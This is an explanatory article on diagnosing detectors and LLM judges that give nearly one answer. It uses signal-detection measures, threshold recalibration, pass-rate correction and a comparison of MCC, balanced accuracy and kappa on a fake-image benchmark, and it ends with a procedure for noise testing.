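Under noise, the speech detector labelled 490 of 500 fake clips and 460 of 500 real clips "fake". Two faults could produce those counts. Noise may have pushed the scores of both classes above the threshold while leaving the fakes well above the real clips, in which case a higher threshold would fix the detector. Or it may have mixed the two sets of scores together, in which case no threshold can separate them. Telling the faults apart requires either the scores, which the matrix doesn't include, or an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

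### Two bell curves

The usual assumption comes from signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. It is that the scores of the real clips and the scores of the fakes each form a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread, and that the fakes have a higher average. The TPR is the share of the fakes' curve above the threshold, and the FPR is the share of the real clips' curve above it.

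The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR).

Here z is the inverse normal function, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. If 90% of the fakes score above the threshold, the average fake lies z(90%) = 1.28 standard deviations above it.

The criterion c measures the position of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as −½[z(TPR) + z(FPR)], the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means that the classifier leans towards "positive". In the paper's example, two language models had to decide when a request called for an outside tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time. The models could tell the two kinds of request apart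 about equally well, but they needed opposite corrections.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. A confusion matrix gives one point on this curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real clip, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. If the scores form two equally wide bell curves, AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the normal function that turns standard deviations back into proportions. The highest possible average of TPR and TNR is then Φ(d′/2), with the threshold halfway between the peaks.

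The table applies these formulas to the hypothetical detector. The last column shows a different kind of noise, which only adds two standard deviations to every clean score.

| | Clean audio | Noisy audio | Clean scores, all raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
| FPR | 10% | 92% | 76% |
| d′ | 2.56 | 0.65 | 2.56 |
| c | 0 | −1.73 | −2.00 |
| AUC | 0.965 | 0.68 | 0.965 |
| Mean of TPR and TNR, old threshold | 90% | 53% | 62% |
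| Mean of TPR and TNR, best threshold | 90% | 63% | 90% |

In the last column, the detector flags 88% of a balanced test set because the same amount was added to every score. This doesn't change which of two clips scores higher, so AUC stays at 0.965, and raising the threshold by two standard deviations fully restores performance. In the noisy column, the threshold is also badly placed, but the peaks have moved closer together, so the best new threshold recovers only 10 of the 37 points lost.

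The ten fakes that the noisy detector missed indicate that it lost information. If noise had only shifted the scores, a shift large enough to flag 92% of the real clips would have pushed virtually all 500 fakes over the threshold. Ten cases are limited evidence, though, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from 0.35 to 0.95.

If the detector flags every clip, z(100%) is infinite and d′ is undefined, so the matrix can't be used to tell a misplaced threshold from lost information. Raising every clean score by five standard deviations would give almost the same matrix as scores that carry no information, but only the first detector could be repaired by moving its threshold.

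The formula also helps interpret the results of DFFreq, the image detector whose failure on text-heavy pictures Zhang and colleagues called "threshold collapse". On undamaged images, its two rates imply a d′ of about 2.2, so a misplaced threshold could largely explain its low recall there. On speckled images, they imply a d′ of only about 0.4, which suggests that information was lost as well. d′ can't be calculated for compressed images, nearly all of which DFFreq classified as real.

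### How much depends on the shape of the scores

These estimates depend on the assumption of equal bell curves. Without any assumption about shape, the noisy matrix is compatible with an AUC anywhere from 0.08 to 0.98. If the 460 flagged real clips all score just above the threshold and the 490 flagged fakes score well above them, a slightly higher threshold would clear every real clip and still catch 98% of the fakes. If the flagged real clips score higher than the flagged fakes, the ranking is mostly backwards.

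Unequal spreads are common enough to matter. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption of equal spreads on three language models, using each model's confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the spreads are equal, plotting z(TPR) against z(FPR) at many thresholds should give a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and as low as 0.52, so the scores of the right answers were more spread out than those of the wrong ones.

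That study did not involve fakes, but similarly unequal spreads would change the diagnosis here. If the slope for the noisy speech detector were 0.6, the same matrix would imply an AUC of 0.85 rather than 0.68, and the best threshold would give a mean of 79% rather than 63%. If instead the real clips had the wider spread by the same ratio, the AUC would be 0.44.

The detector LASTED had a misplaced threshold on *REALIS*, a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images. *REALIS* (2026) reports that LASTED caught only 12% of the fakes in one part of the dataset and flagged fewer than 0.05% of the real images. From the matrix alone, LASTED appears to answer "real" to almost everything. Its AUC was 0.81, so its scores ranked the images fairly well, but nearly all the scores for both classes were below the default threshold of 0.5. The equal-variance formula would have overestimated the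 AUC, giving at least 0.93 from those two rates.

The AUC depends on how much the two classes' scores overlap, which depends on the gap between the classes relative to the spread within each. Scores can bunch together without lowering the AUC if the fakes still score above the real clips.

### Repairing a detector with one added constant

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues tried this repair on nine image detectors in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026). The detectors often classified fake images from unfamiliar generators as real, even on balanced tests. The team didn't change the networks. They added one constant to every score, which is equivalent to moving the threshold.

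Their argument starts from Bayes' theorem. A detector's raw score f(x) estimates the log-odds that image x is fake, given the images and the class mix in its training data. If real images look the same in use as they did in training, the correct log-odds for the new data are

f(x) + ln[P_new(x | fake) / P_train(x | fake)] + the change in the log-odds of the class mix.

The last term is the same for every image, but the middle term usually varies because it compares how likely a particular image is among the new fakes with how likely it is among the training fakes. Yang and colleagues assume that the middle term is roughly constant, reasoning that each generator departs from the training fakes in a consistent way. Under that assumption, the whole correction is a single number.

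Taken literally, that assumption is very restrictive. Because probabilities add up to 1, the new fakes can't all be less likely than before, and they can all be more likely by the same factor only if they are a subset of the fakes the detector trained on. An unfamiliar generator produces mostly fakes outside that training set. But moving a threshold can help even where this derivation fails, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

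The team chose the constant in two ways, each using about 100 images from the test data. When they knew the true classes, they estimated each class's score distribution and chose the threshold that minimised FNR + FPR, which is the same as maximising Youden's J. Without the true classes, they set the threshold at the average score. The table shows some of the accuracies on GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators and equal numbers of real and fake images.

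| Detector and fakes | Old threshold | New threshold, classes known | New threshold, classes unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE, average of eight generators | 81.8% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Fusing, average of eight generators | 76.2% | 90.2% | 80.9% |
| CNNSpot, average of eight generators | 69.4% | 74.4% | 70.9% |
| RINE, GLIDE only | 53.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| CNNSpot, BigGAN only | 50.0% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

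The nine detectors' average gains ranged from 4.9 to 16.2 percentage points with the classes known, and from 1.5 to 15.8 without. In the last two rows, RINE on GLIDE's images and CNNSpot on BigGAN's both started near 50%, so accuracy alone would suggest that both had failed completely. However, RINE's scores still separated the classes almost perfectly, while CNNSpot's did not. Using the average score as the threshold lowered CNNSpot's accuracy to well below chance, which suggests that many of the fakes scored lower than the real images.

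The difficulty in GenImage comes from unfamiliar generators rather than damaged images, but Yang and colleagues also tested compression and blur on a second benchmark, with 16 sets of images. Comparing accuracy before and after the repair gives a rough idea of how much of the harm came from the threshold.

| Detector | Images | Old threshold | New threshold, classes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | Undamaged | 70.8% | 78.2% |
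| CNNSpot | JPEG, quality 90 | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| AIDE | Undamaged | 92.8% | 94.4% |
| AIDE | JPEG, quality 90 | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| LNP | Undamaged | 81.1% | 88.4% |
| LNP | Heavier blur | 69.2% | 69.9% |

CNNSpot seems to lose nearly eight points under compression, but it loses less than one with the right threshold. Its training included compressed and blurred images, which may explain why so much of the information survived. A new threshold recovers about 15 of the 33 points AIDE lost, but it barely helps LNP under blur. LNP relies on patterns in an image's fine noise, and blur probably removes them.

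The repair also had limited effect on Chameleon, a set of about 15,000 photographs and 11,000 generated images that people had mistaken for real. Always answering "real" would score about 57%, and seven of the nine detectors started between 57% and 59%. After the repair, none exceeded 68%. RINE, which had gained the most on GenImage, gained 0.3 points when the classes were known and lost 1.5 points when they were not. The scores of the two classes overlapped heavily for all nine detectors, and Yang and colleagues concede that moving the threshold may not be enough in such cases.

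The version that doesn't need the true classes has another weakness. The average score lies halfway between two equal bell curves only if half the images are fake. If the speech detector's scores all rose by two standard deviations and 5% of the clips were fake, a threshold at the average would catch 99% of the fakes but flag 45% of the real clips. It would also flag about half of any batch, even one with no fakes or one whose scores were unrelated to the true classes. In that last case, the matrix would no longer look lopsided, but the classifier would be guessing at random instead of always giving the same answer.

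### When input quality varies

A single constant can correct a shift only if every input shifts by the same amount. Suppose half of the speech detector's clips are clean, and noise raises the scores of the other half by two standard deviations. With a separate threshold for each group, the mean of TPR and TNR would be 90%. With the best shared threshold, it would be 80%, because that threshold is too high for the clean clips and too low for the noisy ones.

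The AUC of the whole batch also falls, from 0.965 to about 0.90, because some clean fakes now score lower than noisy real clips. Within each group, the AUC is still 0.965. A drop in the AUC of a mixed batch therefore doesn't prove that noise destroyed information, since part of the drop may come from comparing clips of different quality.

Knowing the quality of each input doesn't always help, because damage can shift the scores of one class but not the other. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) measured how WebP compression affected scores from two versions of its basic image detector, each built on a different image model. The scores of real images rose by 0.90 and 1.10 standard deviations, while those of generated images hardly changed. When the researchers estimated the shift from real images and subtracted it from both classes, the real images returned almost to their original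 scores, but the generated ones fell by 1.03 and 0.80 standard deviations. This correction can't restore the gap between the classes because it subtracts the same amount from both.

Image format can matter even when the images look the same. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) found that a threshold tuned on images with one encoding could not be used unchanged on images with another.

### Examples that make a judge lenient

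A language model acting as a judge has no threshold for its developer to adjust, but changing its prompt can have a similar effect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured this with six open models and their further-trained versions, which judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average. It changed d′ by only 0.14, in no consistent direction.

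Laubrock calculated d′ from how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other, so the measure still worked when a model gave nearly every text the same answer. In some cases the preferences ranked the texts the wrong way round. A moved criterion can't cause that, because it shifts the preference for every text by the same amount.

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, may have found another moved criterion. Their judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. Its prompt contained four worked examples with verdicts, and the researchers varied how many of the verdicts were "yes". The judge judged the same 200 answers each time. Two people had labelled them, another language model had settled their disagreements, and 56.5% were labelled acceptable.

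The rates, d′, and c below are calculated from the published counts of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers to questions from the NExT-QA benchmark.

| "Yes" and "no" examples | Accepted | TPR | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 73.5% | 37.9% | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| 2 and 2 (set A) | 55.5% | 62.8% | 46.0% | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| 2 and 2 (set B) | 55.0% | 68.1% | 37.9% | 0.78 | −0.08 |
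| 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 93.8% | 75.9% | 0.84 | −1.12 |

With three "yes" examples, the judge accepted far more answers, both good and bad. Its criterion moved by about one standard deviation, while its d′ stayed within the range of the other three sets. The same pattern appears on a second benchmark, MSVD-QA. These results fit a moved criterion, but with so few answers, each d′ is uncertain by nearly half a unit in either direction, so the judge could have lost some information without a detectable change in d′.

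Ahmad and colleagues did not record how strongly the judge preferred "yes" to "no" for each answer. A record of those preferences would have shown directly whether the scores had shifted or merged. They tested only one set with mostly "yes" verdicts, and it also had a different mix of question types. They argue from other comparisons that the mix of questions can't explain a jump of this size.

It is also unclear why three "no" examples didn't make the judge stricter. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards accepting answers, so "no" examples must first offset that tendency. Their figures offer little support for this explanation, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the human annotators did.

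### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often want to know only what share of a model's answers are good, and they can sometimes estimate this without repairing the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. If a share θ of the answers are good, the judge passes θ × TPR of them correctly and (1 − θ) × FPR wrongly. Its pass rate p is therefore

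p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR = FPR + θ × J,

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − FPR) / J.

A judge with a J of 0.21, at the edge of the range that Jain and colleagues usually found, might pass 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones. Its pass rate would then vary by only 21 points between a set of entirely bad answers and a set of entirely good ones. A pass rate of 94% would mean that about 90.5% of the answers are good, and a pass rate of 95% would mean about 95.2%, so an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the estimated share of good answers.

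If J is zero, the pass rate equals the FPR regardless of how many answers are good, and the formula divides zero by zero. The simplest case is a judge that passes everything. The correction also estimates only how many answers are good, not which ones.

The correction uses labels and not scores, so a misplaced threshold harms it even when no information is lost. In the prompt study, the judge with three "yes" examples had about the same d′ as the judge with three "no" examples, but its J was 0.18, compared with 0.36 for the other judge. The correction would therefore magnify errors in its pass rate about twice as much.

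The judge's rates are uncertain too, because developers have to estimate them from answers that people have labelled. If people label 100 good and 100 bad answers, the judge rates an unlimited number, and 90% of answers are actually good, then the estimated share of good answers has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points either way for the judge with a J of 0.21. Using only human labels on 200 randomly chosen answers would give a margin of about four points.

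Lee and colleagues work out that if the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The correction allows the share of good answers to change, but it assumes that the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same, and noise changes them. Suppose the speech detector's developers used its clean-audio rates to estimate the share of fake clips in a noisy batch. If the detector flagged 95% of the clips, they would get (0.95 − 0.10)/0.80, or 106%. They could tell from this impossible result that the rates had changed, but milder noise could produce a wrong estimate that looks reasonable.

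*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening when the judged model changes. Two judges graded biology answers from the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. They were much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected scores put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge rates put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. The confidence intervals excluded the true difference.

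Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but with the weaker judge the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, handled the low J better, putting Gemma ahead but overestimating its lead. PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust that average. As J approaches zero, so does the adjustment, and the estimate then depends only on the human labels.

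## Single scores that expose a one-class predictor, and their limits

A program that labels every clip "fake" can have high accuracy and a high F1 score if most of the clips are fake. Its balanced accuracy, Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and Cohen's kappa are the same as a random guesser's, whatever the mix of classes. These three scores are less dependable when a detector gives one answer almost every time, and they can rank two detectors differently.

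### The scores of a constant predictor

Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as J. A constant predictor has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

MCC is the correlation between the true classes and the predicted labels, with each coded as 0 or 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and its formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

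If a detector labels everything "fake", TN and FN are both zero, so the MCC formula gives 0/0, and MCC is set to zero by convention. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, justify this by putting a small number ε in each empty cell. As ε shrinks, the numerator shrinks in proportion to ε but the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so the ratio approaches zero.

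Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the accuracy expected by chance. Let π be the base rate and q the predicted-positive rate. Someone who labelled a random share q of the cases positive would have an expected accuracy of

p = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q),

and kappa is (accuracy − p) / (1 − p). For a program that always answers "fake", q is 1, so p and accuracy both equal π and kappa is zero. According to Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, kappa began in psychology as a measure of agreement between two judges. Weather forecasters call it the Heidke skill score. It is 0.36 for Finley's tornado forecasts and zero for never forecasting a tornado.

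The table gives the scores of the hypothetical speech detector on 500 fake and 500 real clips.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | J | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, clean audio | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detector, noisy audio | 53% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Always "fake" | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four scores drop sharply under noise, but MCC stays more than twice as high as J.

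### VendorBench-100

*VendorBench-100*, a July 2026 test of fake-image detectors, shows how these scores work in practice. It ran 36 detectors on the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real. Five were commercial services, seven were general-purpose AI models that accept images, and 24 were open-source programs.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult images. The fakes include face swaps, stills from generated videos, and real photographs partly altered with a phone's AI tools. Most of the images are small and heavily recompressed, and 78 are at most 256 pixels on the longer side. Each detector scored how likely an image was to be fake, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as "fake".

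They ranked the detectors by MCC because a detector that always answered "fake" would have an accuracy of 79% and an F1 of 0.88 on these images. Only three of the 36 detectors beat those figures. Two of them, the commercial services Neural Defend and Reality Defender, came first and second by MCC, with 0.876 and 0.646. The third, the open-source detector dima806, labelled 98 of the 100 images "fake".

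The paper prints rates instead of counts, but the counts follow from the rates and the class sizes.

| Detector | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 66 | 13 | 2 | 19 | 85% | 0.90 | 87% | 0.646 |
| dima806 | 79 | 0 | 19 | 2 | 81% | 0.89 | 55% | 0.277 |
| DRCT | 28 | 51 | 2 | 19 | 47% | 0.51 | 63% | 0.230 |
| DeCLIP | 0 | 79 | 0 | 21 | 21% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
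| GLM-5.2 | 71 | 8 | 21 | 0 | 71% | 0.83 | 45% | −0.152 |

DeCLIP labelled every image "real", while dima806 labelled almost every image "fake". Their accuracies differ by 60 percentage points because most of the images were fake, but their balanced accuracies differ by only five.

GLM-5.2, a Zhipu AI model listed in the paper as zai_glm52, labelled 92 images "fake" and eight "real". All eight were fakes, so it did slightly worse than if it had answered "fake" every time. Balanced accuracy and MCC show this, but accuracy and F1 do not.

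In the paper's table, the detector wvolf_vit caught only 15 of the 79 fakes and flagged 14 of the 21 real images, so it was wrong more often than right on both classes. This contradicts the paper's claim that every detector that failed either missed fakes or flagged real images, and that none did both. Another detector, ateeqq_siglip2, labelled 81 images "fake", close to the true number of 79, although the paper describes it as calling nearly every image fake. It failed because of which images it chose, flagging 20 of the 21 real images and missing 18 fakes.

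### Why dima806 ranked eighth

The paper states that MCC rises only when a detector does well on both classes. Yet dima806 ranked eighth of 36 detectors by MCC while correctly labeling only two of the 21 real images. DRCT ranked 13th, even though its Youden's J was 0.26 and dima806's was 0.095. Ranking by J would put DRCT 12th and dima806 21st.

The formula for MCC explains the difference. Suppose a test has P fakes and N real images. The top of the fraction is then

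P × TPR × N × (1 − FPR) − N × FPR × P × (1 − TPR) = P × N × J.

The bottom is the square root of P × N multiplied by the number of images labelled "fake" and the number labelled "real". Dividing, and writing the counts as shares of the test set, gives

MCC = J × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))].

The base rate π is the same for every detector on the test, but q varies between detectors. The product q(1 − q) is largest when a detector uses both labels equally and approaches zero when it nearly always gives the same one. A small J can therefore produce a fairly large MCC if the detector gives one label often enough.

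For dima806, q is 0.98 and the square root is 2.9, so a J of 0.095 becomes an MCC of 0.277. For DRCT, q is 0.30 and the square root is 0.89, so a J of 0.26 becomes an MCC of 0.23. A program that answered "fake" for 99 images and "real" for one image that was real would have an MCC of 0.19, enough for 19th place. If it picked that one image at random, it would have a 21% chance of being right.

The ranking also depends on the class mix. If the two detectors kept the same rates on a balanced test, DRCT would have the higher MCC, 0.31 compared with 0.22.

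*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) derives the same formula and criticizes MCC for scoring lopsided predictions higher. In one example, with 500 cases of each class, two classifiers both have a J of 0.10. The one that makes 225 errors on each class has an MCC of 0.10. The one that makes all 450 of its errors on a single class has an MCC of 0.23, even though how often a classifier gives each label is neither good nor bad in itself.

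The paper also notes that the lopsided classifier may be easier to repair, because its threshold is probably badly placed, while the balanced one may already be performing as well as it can. That could justify a higher score for some lopsided detectors, but not for dima806 over DRCT, because DRCT also ranked the images better. Its AUC (the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real image) was 0.87, compared with 0.66 for dima806.

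### The case for MCC

Supporters of MCC point out that it also accounts for how reliable each label is. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show that a high MCC guarantees high values for TPR, TNR, precision and the share of negative labels that are correct. A high balanced accuracy guarantees high values only for TPR, TNR and one of the other two.

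One of their examples is a test for a condition that affects about one person in 1,000. The test has a TPR of 99% and a TNR of 95%, so its balanced accuracy is 97%. But only about 2% of the people who test positive have the condition. A reader could suspect this from the MCC, which is 0.14. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image-analysis software, has a milder example with a balanced accuracy of 0.99 and an MCC of 0.7.

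A low MCC can therefore result from rare positives rather than a poor classifier. Taiwan's mammography programme detects 84% of cancers and correctly identifies 92% of women without cancer, but its MCC is only 0.20. dima806 has a higher MCC, 0.277, even though it correctly identifies less than 10% of real images. Chicco and colleagues recommend using J instead of MCC to compare results from tests with different mixes of classes.

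They also give an example very close to a one-class predictor. A classifier correctly labels 90,000 positive cases and one of 11 negative cases, but labels the other ten positive. Its J is 0.09 and its MCC is 0.30. If it had also mislabelled that one negative case, its MCC would have been zero.

To measure how close a classifier is to guessing, Chicco and colleagues imagine students who copy some of the answers to a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. As with Peirce's two witnesses, J equals the share of answers that are not guessed, but MCC can differ from it. Chicco and colleagues therefore recommend J or balanced accuracy for this purpose, although they prefer MCC as a general default. Their advice supports using J to catch a one-class predictor.

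Some of MCC's reputation also comes from repetition of the claim that it is "generally regarded as" a balanced measure. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) traced this claim to Wikipedia and concluded that it reflected the opinions of three anonymous editors, not published evidence.

### The case for balanced accuracy

*Balanced Accuracy* bases its argument on judges used to compare how often different models break a rule. The pass-rate formula implies that such a judge, on average, shrinks the measured difference between two models to J times the true difference.

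The researchers tested this reasoning in 100,000 simulations, each with five models with different true rates and three judges with randomly chosen TPRs and FPRs. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the models best in 75% of simulations. The figure was 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. Because the two rates were chosen at random, half of the judges were worse than guessing, which is probably unrealistic.

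The simulations did not include MCC, but one of the paper's examples suggests it might have done well. Two judges each label 1,000 answers, 200 of which break a rule. Judge A catches 25% of the violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other answers. Judge B catches 20% and wrongly flags none. The paper calls A the better judge because its J is 0.225 and B's is 0.20. But the MCC calculated from the counts is 0.35 for A and 0.41 for B.

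Judge B is slightly better for comparing models. J determines the size of the measured difference, but the measured rates also vary by chance. This variation is proportional to √[q(1 − q)], which also appears in the formula for MCC. Suppose one model breaks the rule 20% of the time and another 25%, and each judge labels 1,000 answers from each model. Judge A would put the models in the right order about 83% of the time, and judge B about 86%.

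Rare but reliable labels can therefore be useful for comparing averages over many cases, which gives MCC's bonus some justification. They are much less useful for deciding about individual images. Of the 100 images, dima806 labeled 98 "fake", and that label multiplies the odds that an image is fake by only 1.1.

### The costs hidden in each score

Neither side of this dispute accounts for how much harm each error does. J weights the errors according to the class sizes, as it did for Finley's forecasts, so on the VendorBench images, wrongly flagging one real image lowers J 3.8 times as much as missing one fake.

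Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows how this can affect a decision. In an invented medical test, 25% of one group and 75% of another have a disease, and the test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. J selects the same threshold for both groups, but if the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is different for each group. Using J implies that how bad a missed diagnosis is depends on how common the disease is in the group, and Smits doubts that a doctor would see it that way.

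Kappa implies a different set of weights. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) show in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* that kappa ranks classifiers in the same order as a ratio of weighted correct answers to all weighted answers. For the VendorBench images, their formula gives a real image correctly labeled real about 14 times the weight of a fake correctly labeled fake, and gives the two kinds of error equal weight. Few people who report kappa are likely to have chosen these weights deliberately.

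How MCC weighs errors is harder to state because it depends on how often the classifier uses each label, but the effect is easier to see when developers use MCC to set a threshold. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated two overlapping classes, made positives progressively rarer, and found the threshold with the highest MCC each time.

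| Share of positives | TPR at the highest MCC | TNR at the highest MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.7% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 57.9% | 96.4% |
| 1% | 31.5% | 99.4% |

The classes overlapped by the same amount throughout, and only their sizes changed. At the threshold with the highest J, TPR and TNR would both be about 84% at every base rate. Swapping the two classes doesn't change MCC, so the result would be reversed in a test with 90% fakes, where a detector tuned on MCC would catch about 96% of the fakes but clear only 58% of the real clips. MCC exposes a constant predictor, but tuning on it can still push a detector towards the more common class.

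Holzmann and Klar propose modified versions of MCC with an extra setting that limits this effect. Choosing that setting still means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional positive found.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* recommends stating the costs instead. Its preferred score is the total cost of a classifier's errors divided by the cost of the better constant answer. A value of 1 or more means the classifier is no better than always giving that answer. The table applies this score to the VendorBench counts.

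| Detector | False alarm as bad as a miss | False alarm five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| dima806 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| DRCT | 2.52 | 0.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.38 | 1.43 |

Reality Defender is the best of the four and GLM-5.2 is worse than a constant answer under both assumptions. The order of dima806 and DRCT depends on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, and it changes when a false alarm is three times as bad. These figures also depend on 79% of the images being fake. If only 5% were fake and the detectors' rates stayed the same, DRCT would do less harm than dima806 unless a miss was more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm.

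### What AUC shows about a threshold

AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't reveal a bad one. The commercial service TruthScan had the second-highest AUC in VendorBench-100, at 0.92. At a threshold of 0.5, it labeled every real image correctly but caught only 28 of the 79 fakes. Hive, another commercial service, had an AUC of 0.90 and caught 24. Reality Defender had a slightly lower AUC, at 0.89, but it caught 66 fakes and wrongly flagged only two real images.

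Claude Opus 4.8 had the same four counts as TruthScan but an AUC of only 0.79. TruthScan's scores separated the classes better, so TruthScan probably had more to gain from a new threshold. If its scores formed two equally wide bell curves, one for each class, the best threshold would raise its balanced accuracy from 68% to about 84%. The researchers suggest that future work adjust each detector's threshold, but they did not test this.

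They report that several detectors had a high AUC but a disappointing MCC, while none had a strong MCC and a weak AUC. Arithmetic largely explains this. Whenever a detector flags a fake and clears a real image, the fake must have the higher score. AUC is therefore at least TPR × TNR, which is 0.76 for Reality Defender. So a detector that labels both classes well must have a fairly high AUC, but one with a high AUC can still label images poorly.

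*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, a 2023 paper by Chicco and Jurman, argues that MCC should become the standard measure. MCC has the advantage of evaluating the labels that users receive, but AUC can reveal a fault that those labels hide. DeCLIP labelled every image "real", so its balanced accuracy was 50% and its MCC was zero. Its AUC was 0.28 because it usually scored real images as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. Lowering the threshold would have produced some "fake" labels, but mostly on real images.

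AUC is also more relevant when the decision doesn't depend on the threshold. Flores and colleagues distinguish between deciding each case separately and acting on a fixed number of cases. A moderator who can check only 20 images a day could take the 20 with the highest scores, whatever labels the detector gave them.

Any single score for a detector used at its default threshold should be accompanied by its TPR and TNR. The detectors TruthScan and ntire2026_deepfake both had a balanced accuracy of 68%, but TruthScan caught 35% of the fakes and correctly labeled all the real images, while ntire2026_deepfake caught 54% and correctly labeled 81%. A newsroom that can't risk calling a genuine photograph fake would have reason to prefer TruthScan, and one with staff to check every flagged image might prefer ntire2026_deepfake. If the developers also publish how many images of each class they tested,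 readers can rebuild the matrix and decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

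## Testing a detector under noise so that the failure shows

Developers can catch a one-class failure before release if they design the noise test to reveal it. Each step in this procedure removes one way of missing the failure.

1. Use the same real and fake clips at every noise level, including none. If the clips change, the rates can change for reasons unrelated to noise.
2. Degrade both classes in the same way. If only one class is noisy, the detector can score well by recognising noise.
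3. Keep the threshold that the product ships with. Users can't retune it on clips whose true class they don't know.
4. Print one confusion matrix for each kind and level of noise. An average over several conditions may describe none of them.
5. Print the scores of "always fake" and "always real" beside the results. Readers can then see how much a detector could score without examining any clips.
6. Save the detector's scores as well as its labels, because the labels alone can't separate a misplaced threshold from lost information.

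Reusing the clips also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose mild noise lowers the TNR on 500 real clips from 90% to 87%. With different clips in each condition, a gap of three points could easily be due to chance. With the same clips, the developers might find that 20 changed from "real" to "fake" and five changed the other way, an imbalance that would be unlikely if noise had no effect.

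*REALIS* follows much of this procedure. It distorts both real and generated images, compares each with its undamaged version, and counts both kinds of error at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Under every group of distortions, general-purpose AI models with image input flagged more real images as generated and missed fewer generated ones, so recall alone would have suggested that distortion improved them. Conventional detectors usually made more errors of both kinds.

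The benchmark also shows why the baselines matter. It weights the two classes equally when calculating F1, so a detector that always answered "generated" would score 0.67. On the hardest undamaged images, the detectors trained on the dataset averaged only 0.51. The second-best detector, EFFORT, scored 0.68, but it flagged 59% of the real images as generated.

### What pooling hides

The table reports the hypothetical speech detector's results as the procedure recommends, and adds a row that merges the two conditions.

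| Condition | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | TNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Noisy audio | 490 | 10 | 460 | 40 | 98% | 8% | 53% |
| Clean and noisy merged | 940 | 60 | 510 | 490 | 94% | 49% | 71.5% |
| Always "fake" | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "real" | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

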